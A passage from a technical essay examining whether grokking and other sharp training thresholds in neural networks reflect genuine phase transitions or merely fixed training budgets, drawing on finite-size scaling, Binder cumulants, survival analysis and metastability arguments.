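Runs from two starting points may also fail to reach the same result in any practical amount of training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers with random starting weights of different sizes. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, all the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training data, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged, and they conclude that undertraining isn't the cause. With Adam, the gap was only 4.3 percentage points.

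Their own theory allows another reading. They propose that under plain stochastic gradient descent, the starting point's influence fades at a rate set by the sum of the squared learning rates, divided by the number of examples per step. By that measure, 5,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 have the same effect as half an epoch at 0.1. At 0.1, 300 epochs cut the gap to 8.1 points, and matching that at 0.001 would take about three million epochs. The low-rate networks had finished fitting their data, but the influence of their starting points may have barely begun to fade. In the limit of very small steps, it might never fade. A two-sided test could fail in either case.

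The faster-algorithm test weakens the most when applied to deep learning. In a spin glass, the choice of valid moves changes only how fast the simulation reaches equilibrium, whereas a new optimiser can change where training ends. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence. Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how weights affect one another, produced internal representations that occupied fewer dimensions than those from plain gradient descent or AdamW, a variant of Adam. The difference appeared even when all three optimisers started from the same weights.

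If one optimiser generalises at a setting where another fails, the network can represent the general rule and some training method can find it. This doesn't prove that the failing optimiser would eventually have succeeded, and Kyo's switch away from Adam didn't prove it either. Testing that requires training for longer with the original optimiser.

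## Finite-size scaling applied to grokking

Finite-size scaling helps test whether a sweep that passes the tests for equilibrium shows a phase transition or only a crossover. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to grokking in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* and concluded that a small transformer has a transition-like boundary at about 40% of an addition table. They stopped every run at 40,000 steps, regardless of the table's size.

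### How curves for different sizes collapse

Near a continuous transition, the correlation length ξ grows as |g − g_c|^(−ν), and the order parameter of an infinite magnet vanishes as |g − g_c|^β. A magnet with side L follows these laws only until ξ reaches L, which happens at a distance of about L^(−1/ν) from the critical point. Closer than that, the curve is rounded. The order parameter there is about L^(−β/ν). Measuring distance and height in these two units gives the scaling form

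m = L^(−β/ν) F[(g − g_c) L^(1/ν)],

where F is the same function for every size. With the right values of g_c, β and ν, a plot of m L^(β/ν) against (g − g_c) L^(1/ν) puts the curves for all sizes on top of one another. Physicists call this data collapse. In the two-dimensional Ising model, ν is 1 and β is 1/8, so doubling the side halves the width of the rounded region and lowers the magnetisation at the critical point by 8%.

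Three adjustable numbers can make almost any set of curves collapse if the sizes span a narrow range. The Binder cumulant avoids most of the fitting. It is

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets average over many measurements. The factor L^(−β/ν) appears to the fourth power above and below the line and cancels, so U depends only on (g − g_c) L^(1/ν). At g = g_c this is zero for every L, and all the curves pass through one point. In a cold magnet m is either +M or −M, which gives U = 2/3. In a hot one m follows a bell curve around zero, which gives U = 0. Larger magnets switch between these values more sharply, so their curves cross. Without a transition at that point, the crossings move as the system grows, as Houdayer found in two-dimensional spin glasses.

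The susceptibility can also distinguish a transition from a crossover. In d dimensions it is proportional to L^d(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨m⟩²), the number of spins times the variance of m. At a transition, its peak grows without bound, as L^(γ/ν). For the two-dimensional Ising model, γ/ν is 7/4, so doubling L multiplies the peak by about 3.4. At a crossover, the correlation length stays finite, so the peak levels off once L is much larger than the maximum correlation length.

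### Treating an addition table as a magnet

Bi and colleagues used the prime p in addition modulo p as the system size. The control parameter was f, the fraction of the p² sums used for training. In every run, the network had two layers and a width of 128, and they trained it using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0005, a weight decay of 1.0 and 512 examples per step.

Their order parameter measures the network's internal activations instead of its accuracy. They fed held-out sums to the network, recorded the 128 activations that lead into the output, and found the independent directions in which those activations vary. The spectral head–tail contrast, or HTC, is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the total variance along the five strongest directions and the total variance along all the others. If all 128 directions varied equally, the HTC would be −3.2, and if the top five held 90%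 of the variance, it would be 2.2. Networks that have grokked addition represent numbers with a few regular waves, which should raise the HTC.

The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251, ten fractions from 0.15 to 0.80 and 50 seeds per setting, for a total of 6,500 runs. The second covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, for 3,300 runs. Only two of its primes, 307 and 397, were new. Bi and colleagues averaged over seeds to calculate U and used the variance between seeds as the susceptibility.

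| Measure | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction where the curves of U cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of unlimited growth | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The rise in HTC became steeper as p grew, and the crossings showed no significant drift with size.

The third row compares two curves fitted to the height of the susceptibility peak: a power of p, which grows forever, and a multiple of 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, scores a fitted curve as

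AIC = n log(SS/n) + 2k,

where n is the number of data points, SS the sum of the squared errors and k the number of adjustable parameters. A lower score is better, and the last term penalises flexible curves. Both curves here have two parameters, so the difference is n times the logarithm of the ratio of their squared errors. With 13 points, a difference of 11.4 means that the levelling curve had 2.4 times the squared error of the power law. If the second fit used six points, 16.8 means about 16 times.

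AIC ranks only the curves in the comparison, and the levelling curve can't rise faster than linearly in p. If the peak rose faster than that over these primes and levelled off later, AIC would therefore still favour a power law. Bi and colleagues call their alternative simple and don't claim to have tested every kind of crossover. The data are also noisy, since a variance estimated from 50 seeds has an error of about 20% even when the values are normally distributed.

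They left open whether the transition is continuous or first-order. At a first-order transition two phases coexist, so the seeds should split into two groups and U should dip below zero. U did dip below zero at the two largest primes, but the seeds formed a single group. Data collapse also failed to determine the exponents, and estimates of 1/ν by other methods ranged from 0.5 to 3.0.

### How precisely the boundary is known

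The move from 0.390 to 0.418 is probably within the error. An earlier analysis of the first sweep put the boundary at 0.411 for addition and 0.431 for multiplication. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo p is the same task as addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed, so two nearly identical tasks gave boundaries 0.02 apart. The fractions nearest the boundary in the first sweep were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50.

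The narrower spread in the second sweep is also less impressive than it looks. All its fractions lay within a window 0.10 wide, so even crossings scattered at random across it would have a standard deviation of only 0.029. Bi and colleagues also excluded outlying crossings and kept only the main branch.

Another problem is that the susceptibility isn't scaled by system size. In a magnet, the variance of m at the critical point shrinks with size as L^(−2β/ν), and the susceptibility peak grows only because the variance is multiplied by L^d. Bi and colleagues instead multiply the variance by the number of seeds, which is 50 at every prime, so their growing peak means that the variance itself grows. This is possible because HTC has no upper limit, but the scaling form would then need a negative β, with HTC at the boundary increasing with p. They describe their susceptibility as an operational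 measure and don't claim that it matches the one in physics. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the broader criticism that studies of grokking as a phase transition don't derive their scaling behaviour.

### Adding time to the scaling form

The scaling form describes systems in equilibrium. For a system that has run for t steps it needs a second argument:

m = L^(−β/ν) F[(g − g_c) L^(1/ν), t L^(−z)],

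where z is the exponent that links relaxation time to size. When t is much longer than L^z for every system, the second argument stops mattering and the simpler form returns. Another option is to increase t in proportion to L^z, which keeps the second argument constant. *Finite Size Scaling and Critical Exponents in Critical Relaxation* shows the effect for magnets of side L and 2L, whose curves match after their times are rescaled by a factor of 2^z.

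If t is the same for all sizes, the larger systems are further from equilibrium, and the curves of U need not cross at g_c. A fixed time can also hide a real transition. In *Corrections to scaling in the dynamic approach to the phase transition* (2014), simulations of 10,000 steps gave nearly the same results on lattices of side 100, 150 and 200, because the correlation length, which grows with time, was still far shorter than any of these sides.

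A neural network whose depth plays the part of time shows how much this matters. Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, followed two signals through untrained networks and measured the difference ρ between them at layer l. At the critical point, networks of width n followed

ρ = n^(−1) f(l/n).

Their fitted equation, for signals that start out uncorrelated, gives nρ ≈ 0.96 at layer 100 for a network of width 50 and nρ ≈ 15 at the same layer for a network of width 400. At layer 800, the wider network has the same l/n of 2 that the narrow one has at layer 100, and its nρ is ≈ 1.02, close to the narrow network's value.

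In the grokking study, t was at most 40,000 steps for every prime. Nobody has measured z for this task, but the number of passes through the training data gives some idea of how unequal the runs were. Song and Ye (2026) found in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* that small transformers can memorise about 0.785 bits per weight, and the last column uses this rate.

| Prime p | Training sums at f = 0.4 | Passes in 40,000 steps | Bits in the answers ÷ bits the network can store |
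|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1,123 | 18,000 | 0.02 |
| 113 | 5,107 | 4,000 | 0.10 |
| 251 | 25,200 | 810 | 0.55 |
| 397 | 63,043 | 325 | 1.4 |

The largest table thus received 56 times fewer passes than the smallest. It may also have been too large for the network to memorise. Bi and colleagues warn that capacity could become the bottleneck at primes far beyond their range, but by this estimate it already matters within their range. The last column is rough because Song and Ye used a slightly different transformer. In Song and Ye's experiments, a network took about 3,100 passes to memorise random answers that filled half its capacity. A run that had neither generalised nor memorised by step 40,000 was clearly unfinished, and such runs at p = 397 could be counted from the training accuracy of the failed runs.

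### A crossing without a long-run threshold

Unequal learning times alone can make the curves sharpen and cross. Suppose every run eventually groks, after an average wait of

τ = 40,000 × exp[−p(f − 0.40)/4]

steps, with the same small chance of success at each step. At f = 0.40 the wait is 40,000 steps for every prime, so 63% of seeds finish within the budget. At f = 0.35, 40% finish for p = 53 but fewer than 1% for p = 397. At f = 0.45 the shares are 86% and nearly 100%. The curves cross at 0.40 and steepen with p, and so would a graph of U if finished and unfinished runs had the same HTC at every prime.

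With ten times the training time, practically every seed finishes at f = 0.40, and the fraction at which 63% finish falls to 0.38 for p = 397 and to 0.23 for p = 53. The formula is invented. As p goes to infinity, the wait below f = 0.40 becomes infinite, so the boundary becomes a real limit on learning in any fixed time, though no finite network has a long-run threshold there. A crossing can also move with the time allowed, as it did in Angelini and colleagues' 3-SAT experiments.

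A mixture of finished and unfinished seeds also affects the variance. If a share q of the seeds have a high HTC and the rest have a low one, the variance between seeds is q(1 − q) times the square of the gap between the two values. The table uses illustrative values of 1 for low and 5 for high.

| Share of seeds finished | Variance | U |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 1.4 | −0.83 |
| 25% | 3.0 | −0.07 |
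| 50% | 4.0 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.67 |

The variance peaks when half the seeds have finished, and the budget determines where that point falls. The peak grows taller with p if the gap also grows, and Bi and colleagues report that the HTC curves both steepen and shift upward at the largest primes. U falls below zero when only a minority of seeds have finished, and is close to 2/3 on both sides of the dip because HTC, unlike magnetisation, doesn't average to zero. If one U curve has a deep, narrow dip and another has a shallow, wide one near the same boundary, they must cross on each side, so these crossings need not indicate a phase transition as they would in a magnet.

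### Evidence that the runs had finished

Bi and colleagues averaged each run's HTC over its last 40 checkpoints, which removes short-term noise. They let a run stop early only if it had grokked, trained for at least 5,000 more steps and kept a steady HTC over its last 20 checkpoints.

These rules protect the successful runs better than the others. The 40 checkpoints cover only 1,000 steps, so a slow change would hardly show. The stopping rule never applied to runs that hadn't grokked, which ended at step 40,000. Even for the successful runs, the permitted variation of 0.02 would let HTC drift by more than one unit over 10,000 steps.

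The shape of the seed distributions is stronger evidence. A mixture of finished and unfinished runs should produce two peaks, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found for networks that either learned a task or failed at it depending on their seed. Bi and colleagues found one peak at every near-critical setting they examined, including some at p = 307 and p = 397.

However, a single peak doesn't rule out unfinished runs. If HTC takes 10,000 steps to rise and different seeds start rising at times spread evenly over the last 10,000 steps, the final values are spread evenly from low to high. Their test for a gap also required a balanced number of seeds on each side, whereas a negative U points to a mixture of mostly low seeds and a few high ones. They also used a smoothed density plot, which should reveal a small second group if it is well separated. Publishing HTC against time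 for individual seeds near the boundary would show whether any were still rising.

Two other studies suggest that 40,000 steps may have been enough even for the largest tables. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) and *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) both find that the delay, measured in steps rather than passes through the data, scales as 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. With the settings of Bi and colleagues, the decay rate measured in the first study gives a time constant of about 4,200 steps, so every run lasted nearly ten time constants. But that study only tested primes up to 113, and the delay also depends on the amount of data. Power and colleagues saw it grow exponentially as they removed data, on every task their networks could learn.

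### Whether the boundary should stay at one fraction

If finite-size scaling holds with a fixed f_c, a network should need about 40% of the sums in any large enough table. Theory for simpler networks predicts that the required fraction falls as the table grows. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer. They proved that early in training, when the features have hardly changed from their random start, such a network can't reach a low squared error on new sums unless it has seen at least a constant fraction of the table. Later the features change, and about p^(5/3) examples are enough, a fraction that shrinks as p^(−1/3). Their experiments supported this scaling.

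*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) derives an even faster decline, proportional to log(p)/p, and finds a close match in networks trained with 20 seeds. One of its networks learned addition modulo 127 from 20% of the table, about half the fraction at the transformer's boundary. So 20% of the table contains enough information to learn addition, at least for that network and training method.

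Between p = 53 and p = 251, a threshold proportional to p^(−1/3) would fall by 40%, and one proportional to log(p)/p by 71%. Bi and colleagues' first sweep should have detected either drop, yet the crossings didn't drift significantly. Mohamadi and colleagues' theorem would suggest a constant fraction for networks that hadn't left the early stage. The constant fraction could also be a genuine property of this transformer. The theorem covers a different architecture, gives no value for the constant and doesn't rule out correct answers with a large squared error.

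The boundary also depends on the optimiser. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found that momentum reduced both the time to grok and the fraction of data required. We would expect this if the training budget set the threshold, since faster learning lets runs with less data generalise before training ends. But Gromov also reports that with too little data a network doesn't generalise even after long training, so there may be a real limit at a somewhat smaller fraction of data.

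### Repeating the grid at longer budgets

The deciding experiment is to run the same grid of primes and fractions for 40,000, 120,000 and 400,000 steps, with everything else unchanged. If the boundary reflects long-run behaviour, the crossings should stay near 0.42 at the larger primes and the curves should keep their shape. If the step budget set the boundary, it should move to lower fractions in the longer runs.

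The expected shift is large enough to see. At the rate Power and colleagues measured on their reordering task, ten times the budget would lower the boundary by about six percentage points. Under Kataria's fitted law, in which the wait is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the amount of data, the boundary would fall to about a third of its current value. The grid would therefore have to extend well below 0.36, the lowest fraction in the second sweep.

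Another test is to compare budgets at a single large prime. In *Virtual walks in the Ising model* (2025), curves of U for different running times crossed at a temperature of about 2.28, close to the exact critical value of 2.27. If grokking has the same kind of transition, the curves for different budgets should also cross at one fraction. Under exponential slowing, the curves would shift sideways as the budget changed, and so would any crossings.

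Some of the work needs no new training. Bi and colleagues logged each run every 25 steps and offer the histories on request. They mention no learning-rate schedule. If the rate was constant, the histories already contain the results for shorter budgets. If the boundary was still falling between steps 20,000 and 40,000, that would be strong evidence that it depends on the budget.

The longer runs look feasible. A batch of 50 seeds at one setting took two to four hours on one GPU. At that rate, extending all 66 settings of the second sweep to 400,000 steps would take about 1,300 to 2,600 GPU-hours, though the largest primes may take longer. Giving p = 397 as many passes as p = 53 would take 2.2 million steps per run, which might be worth doing at a few fractions.

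### Changing the control parameter after training

A sweep can avoid part of this problem by varying something that doesn't affect training. Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Cognition Transition*, added noise to the images given to trained classifiers and found that the drop in accuracy narrows as a power of model size. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, trained networks to recognise digits with 10% dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the neurons, then tested them at other dropout rates. With the size of the training set as the system size, the loss curves crossed at about 60% test dropout. Each curve uses the same trained networks at every test dropout rate, so slow training runs on one side of the crossing can't have produced it.

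The networks on different curves did train separately, on sets of 10,000 to 60,000 examples. Pan and colleagues stopped each run when its validation loss had not improved for 20 epochs, and treated the result as the infinite-time limit. That rule would have ended the best-known grokking run during its long plateau. The evidence for scaling is also weak. Their formula multiplies the distance from the boundary by a power of log N, where N is the number of examples, and that factor changes by only 25% over the whole range. The best collapse still had a reduced chi-squared of 26.6, whereas a fit consistent with the errors would give about 1.

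They also varied the dropout rate during training. Above a rate of about 0.7, with test dropout also at 0.7, the loss hardly changed with the amount of data, and they concluded that the network can't learn at those rates. But heavy dropout also slows learning, so some of those runs may have stopped too early, and slow convergence may again have been mistaken for a phase transition.

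## Stable, metastable or merely slow

A network may still be memorising at the end of its run for any of three reasons. Memorisation may be its long-run state, which no further training would change. It may be a metastable state, which the network will leave after a long and unpredictable wait. Or the network may be moving steadily towards generalisation and need more steps. A plot of final accuracy looks the same in all three cases, but only in the first does the threshold in the plot remain however long the networks are trained.

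### Barriers and waiting times

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row with no ReLU in between. With three matrices, the loss due to a single feature is

E(x) = ½(x − s)² + (3β/2) x^(2/3),

where s is the feature's strength in the data, x is the strength the network has learned, and β is the size of a penalty on squared weights, which acts like weight decay in plain gradient descent. Close to x = 0 the penalty grows faster than the first term shrinks, so ignoring the feature is always a minimum. For s = 0.8, a second minimum, at which the network has learned the feature, exists when β is below 0.351. It has the lower loss only when β is below 0.295. Ignoring the feature is therefore the long-run state above 0.295 and a metastable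 state below it.

Between the two minima the loss rises to a barrier. At β = 0.2, the top of the barrier is 0.0064 above the loss at x = 0. Gradient descent with small steps only moves downhill, so the network needs random kicks to get over. Training supplies them when each step uses a small random batch of examples. The average wait then follows the Kramers–Arrhenius law from chemistry,

τ = τ₀ e^(ΔE/T),

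where ΔE is the height of the barrier and T is an effective temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If ΔE/T is 10, the wait is 22,000 times τ₀. Halving the learning rate makes it 485 million times τ₀, whereas a network that was merely slow would need about twice as many steps. The waits are also highly variable. The chance of escape is the same at every step, so the standard deviation between seeds is as large as the mean.

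To produce such waits, Ersoy and Wiesner first trained networks under a penalty strong enough to remove a feature, then weakened the penalty and continued training. Networks with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs, while those that started without the weaker feature took about 5,500. At five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, the logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in one over the learning rate, with an R² of 0.991. This only slightly favours a barrier, because the same fit would still have had an R² of 0.91 if the times had been proportional to one over the learning rate. Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate would be a better test, because slow downhill movement takes about the same number of steps at any batch size.

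Other details make the barrier less certain. Ersoy and Wiesner give β as 0.32 for these runs and treat the state with both features as the best one. But by the formula above, 0.32 is past the equal-loss point, so ignoring the weaker feature should give a lower loss. The caption of their figure gives β as 0.03, where the barrier is only 0.00002 high. Their closest imitation of grokking used 25 training examples and β = 0.0025, and test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs before it fell. The barrier there is about 10⁻⁸ if the feature has roughly its full strength in the sample. The batch size was 64, so each step probably used all 25 examples and had no sampling noise. That delay looks more like slow growth from very small weights than an escape over a barrier.

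Metastability can also make a real threshold appear in the wrong place. *Geometry of Learning* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2025) raised the penalty in small increments and started each network from the weights of the previous one. The error jumped at certain penalties in networks with two hidden layers but changed smoothly in networks with one. An upward sweep like this keeps the learned state until that state disappears, which for s = 0.8 happens at 0.351, above the real threshold of 0.295. The jump is sharp and repeatable, but it marks the end of a metastable state. A downward sweep would put the threshold too low, because the network would go on ignoring the feature below 0.295 until noise carried it over the barrier.

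The three explanations for a memorising network predict different results in further experiments:

| Memorisation is | Longer run | Spread of waits between seeds | Training without noise | Start from a network that generalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the long-run state | keeps memorising | – | keeps memorising | reverts to memorising |
| metastable | generalises after an unpredictable wait | about as large as the mean | keeps memorising | keeps generalising |
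| a slow stage | generalises after a predictable wait | small | generalises | keeps generalising |

### Kataria's scaling law

Kataria's study of grokking is a good case to test, because it combines a claim about the long run with a formula for the wait. The 384 configurations covered addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, with three network widths, four data fractions from 0.3 to 0.97, four learning rates from 0.001 to 0.03 and weight decays of 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 and 3.0. Each configuration had one seed and up to 150,000 steps. Twenty-eight runs diverged. Of the 356 that completed, 297 reached 95% test accuracy and 59 did not. A fit to the 297 successes gave

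T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64),

where T is the step at which the network generalises, H the width, D the data fraction, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay.

Kataria also conjectures that memorisation is a stable fixed point of training below a critical weight decay of about 1.0, and writes that generalisation there is suppressed "regardless of training duration". The counts rule out the simplest reading, that no configuration below 1.0 generalises. Half of the grid, 192 configurations, had a weight decay of 1.0 or more, so at least 105 of the 297 successes had a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3. When Kataria reran ten configurations with five seeds each, several with a weight decay of 0.3 succeeded every time, including some with the smallest data fraction. One with a weight decay of 0.1 also succeeded with all five seeds, after about 13,000 steps on average.

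The location of the boundary is also doubtful. Kataria reports that fewer than 60% of configurations grokked at a weight decay of 0.1, which could still be more than half, and that the rate rises to above 95% within a factor of three in weight decay. If that rise came between 0.3 and 1.0, more than 40% of runs would have failed at each of 0.1 and 0.3. At least 164 runs completed at those two settings, so at least 66 would have failed, but there were only 59 failures. The rise must therefore come between 0.1 and 0.3, unless Kataria counted the diverged runs as failures. In that case, up to 28 of the failures were numerical breakdowns, which are not evidence of whether memorisation is stable.

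The smaller claim that some configurations with low weight decay would never generalise could still be true, but they may instead have run out of time. Under the fitted law, the combined effects of all four settings make the slowest corner of the grid about 770 times slower than the fastest. The rerun configuration nearest the fastest corner took 350 steps on average, and scaling from it puts the slowest corner at about 155,000 steps, just past the budget. A network there would count as a failure even though the law has no critical weight decay.

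But the law predicts far fewer than 59 such failures. Even from that starting point, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 cuts the predicted wait in the slowest corner to 90,000 steps. Scaling from the rerun with a weight decay of 0.1 gives only 64,000 steps for that corner. Predictions for held-out settings were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and one in ten was wrong by a factor of 2.5 or more. Errors of that size would add a few failures. Either most of the 59 have some other cause, or the waits at low weight decay grow faster than the fit implies.

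Instability is one possible cause of the failures. The diverged runs had high learning rates and low weight decay, and Kataria notes that success at a weight decay of 0.1 depended on the learning rate. Under the law, runs with high learning rates should be the fastest. If the failures cluster at high learning rates, the networks may have been close to diverging, and were neither slow nor in a stable memorising state. If they cluster at low learning rates and small data fractions, lack of time becomes a more likely cause. Kataria has published the logs of all the runs, so anyone could check where the failures cluster.

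The fitted interactions are also evidence against a single critical value. Adding them raised R² from 0.73 to 0.82, and in one of them weight decay has a stronger effect when data are scarce. If Kataria centred the variables, as the unchanged main exponents suggest, the weight-decay exponent is about −0.88 at a data fraction of 0.3 and −0.43 at 0.97. The apparent boundary under a fixed budget would then depend on the data fraction.

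Longer runs would distinguish between the explanations. A real boundary would stop moving, whereas if only the power law held, ten times the training would lower the boundary about 37-fold, from 1.0 to below 0.03, and move it off the grid.

If noise had carried the successful runs over a barrier, the standard deviation between seeds should have been close to 100% of the mean, but Kataria reports a median of 8%. Training also used the whole dataset at every step, so there was no sampling noise. Among 14 successful runs with a clear delay, the size of the weights fell steadily throughout the memorising stage, to a median of 42% of its starting value by the time the network generalised. All of this fits a slow, predictable approach.

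The failed runs were not necessarily slow. Without noise, any barrier makes a metastable state permanent, although Adam with a high learning rate can still jump over small barriers because its steps are large. Kataria could be right that memorisation is a fixed point for some configurations, even if a solution with lower loss exists. The same measurement would help here, because a failed run whose weights were still shrinking at step 150,000 had not finished.

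### Runs that had not finished

Kataria's fit is biased because it leaves out the 59 failures. When an experimenter stops a run before the awaited event, the run is censored and gives only a lower bound on the waiting time. Excluding censored runs removes the longest waits, mostly from the conditions where waits are longest.

Suppose cutting weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 makes every network ten times slower. Three networks that take 10,000, 30,000 and 90,000 steps at 1.0 then take 100,000, 300,000 and 900,000 at 0.1. With a budget of 150,000 steps, all three finish at 1.0, but only the fastest finishes at 0.1. Among the finished runs, the median time rises from 30,000 to 100,000 steps, which gives an exponent of −0.52 instead of the true −1. Kataria's −0.64 may be too shallow for the same reason. If the true exponent were −1, training ten times longer would lower an apparent boundary 10-fold,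 rather than the 37-fold implied by −0.64.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, lost a larger share of the data this way. The study trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53 and tested whether the wait before grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy, a score that combines loss and complexity. The analysis used only the 168 networks that grokked. The trend had the expected direction, but the fit was weak, and the missing two-thirds could have strengthened the trend or reversed it. The study also compared the free energy before and after grokking, whereas the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between the two states. Lakkapragada lists measuring that barrier as future work.

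Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, uses the censored runs as well. It models the probability S(t) that a run is still waiting at step t. A finished run contributes the probability density at its finishing time, and a censored run contributes S(150,000), the probability of lasting at least that long. Kataria fitted a Weibull model to all 356 runs, with

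S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^k),

where τ depends on the settings of the run. For k = 1 the chance of success per step is constant, as it is for escape over a barrier. For k above 1 it rises with time.

The fit gave k = 1.4, so doubling the time already spent raises the chance of success per step by about 32%. Kataria takes this as a sign that a network speeds up once its transition has begun, but the model describes networks that have not yet generalised. A k of 1.4 also implies a spread of 72% between runs with the same settings, whereas Kataria measured 8% between seeds, which would put k at about 15. The fitted value probably reflects differences between configurations that the formula does not account for.

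Kataria reports that the Weibull coefficients have the same signs as those of the original fit but doesn't give their sizes, so we can't tell how much the censored runs change the exponent for weight decay. The model ranks pairs of runs correctly 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Nor could this model have found a real boundary, because S(t) always falls to zero, which means that every run succeeds eventually. Statisticians allow for runs that never succeed with a "cure model",

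S(t) = π + (1 − π) exp(−(t/τ)^k),

where π is the share that never does. With a single budget, a large π and a long τ can explain the same failures. Estimating π requires runs long enough for the curve of successes to level off.

The failed runs also differed from one another. In the time allowed, 301 runs passed 85% test accuracy but only 287 reached 99%. Four of the 14 runs that fell between these thresholds are among the 59 failures, and those four networks were not in a purely memorising state.

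### Starting from a network that generalises

The two-sided test from spin-glass research avoids much of this difficulty, because it can show a network losing its ability to generalise. Varma, Shah and colleagues predicted where that should happen in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They assume that a network can solve its task with two kinds of circuit, or internal mechanism. A memorising circuit stores the training answers, and a generalising circuit computes them. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, the one that gives equally confident answers with smaller weights.

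A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it has to store something for every new example, while a generalising circuit stays equally efficient because it already handles new examples. The two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and memorisation should be the long-run state below that size. Weight decay affects both circuits alike, so the critical size should not depend on its strength, though the time to reach the long-run state may.

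Varma and colleagues tested this with a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They trained it on all 12,769 sums until it generalised, then continued training it on a small subset of them. When the subset was small enough, the network stopped generalising, though its training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. Test accuracy changed sharply with the size of the subset, and the curves were almost the same for different weight decays. They found similar reversals on most of nine further tasks, after training the networks on the subset for 100,000 steps.

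A sweep from random starting weights can't provide this evidence, because a new network that fails to generalise might have generalised with more training. When a generalising network starts to memorise, training has moved it in that direction. Stopping too early can't explain this reversal, although it could cause one to be missed. Training on the smallest subsets therefore favours memorisation in the long run, at least among the solutions this optimiser can reach.

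The two starting points gave different estimates of the dataset size at which the preference changes. Networks that started out generalising ended with about 70% test accuracy at 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from random weights reached about 70% at around 2,000. Someone who ran the sweep from only one starting point could have mistaken either figure for the critical size.

Part of the gap probably comes from unfinished training. Varma and colleagues trained 200 randomly initialised networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and some stayed at a middling test accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network with 1,532 examples reached about 55% at epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs and then rose to 100%. An experimenter who stopped at epoch 15 million could reasonably have reported 55% as its final accuracy. Varma and colleagues expect that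 many of the other networks would also have generalised better with more training.

Varma and colleagues also compared training losses at small dataset sizes. In every case, the network that started out generalising ended with a lower loss than the one that started from random weights. The runs from random weights had therefore not reached the best available solution, even though the paper describes both sets of runs as converged. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is too simple an account, because the starting weights affect which circuits a network learns.

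These results make a critical weight decay near 1.0 less likely. Kataria's smallest data fraction was 0.3, which is about 3,800 sums for addition modulo 113 and well above both of the sizes that Varma and colleagues found. (Bi and colleagues report a boundary above that fraction, at about 40% of the table.) If the theory applies to Kataria's networks, generalisation should be the long-run state at every weight decay on the grid, and the failed runs should be slow or stuck. The architectures differ, though, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is incomplete because grokking also occurs without weight decay.

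One could apply the same test directly to Kataria's boundary by taking networks that generalised at a weight decay of 1.0, lowering the decay to 0.1 and continuing training on the same data. If memorisation is the only stable state at 0.1, the networks should revert to memorising. If they go on generalising for much longer than 150,000 steps, both states can persist at 0.1, and networks trained from random weights fail to generalise there because of where they started.

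### The first-order and glass accounts

Physicists have offered two explanations of the wait. In the first, grokking is a first-order phase transition, like water vapour condensing. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, describe networks that train with added noise until they reach equilibrium. Their order parameter Φ measures how closely the weights of one neuron match a useful feature. In d input dimensions, its probability is

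P(Φ) ∝ e^(−d·S(Φ)),

where S is a function whose shape depends on the amount of data, the noise and the width of the network. With little data, S has its lowest minimum at Φ = 0, so the neurons ignore the feature. With more data, minima near the feature become equally low. Some neurons then move there while others stay behind, much as droplets and vapour coexist. With still more data, the feature minima win and all the neurons join them.

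Rubin and colleagues tested this on 200 networks trained to learn a cubic function. As they lowered the noise, which has an effect similar to adding data, the cubic part of the function began to appear at a noise variance of about 0.18. The change sharpened when they increased the width, the input dimension and the amount of data together, which is the kind of evidence needed to claim a phase transition.

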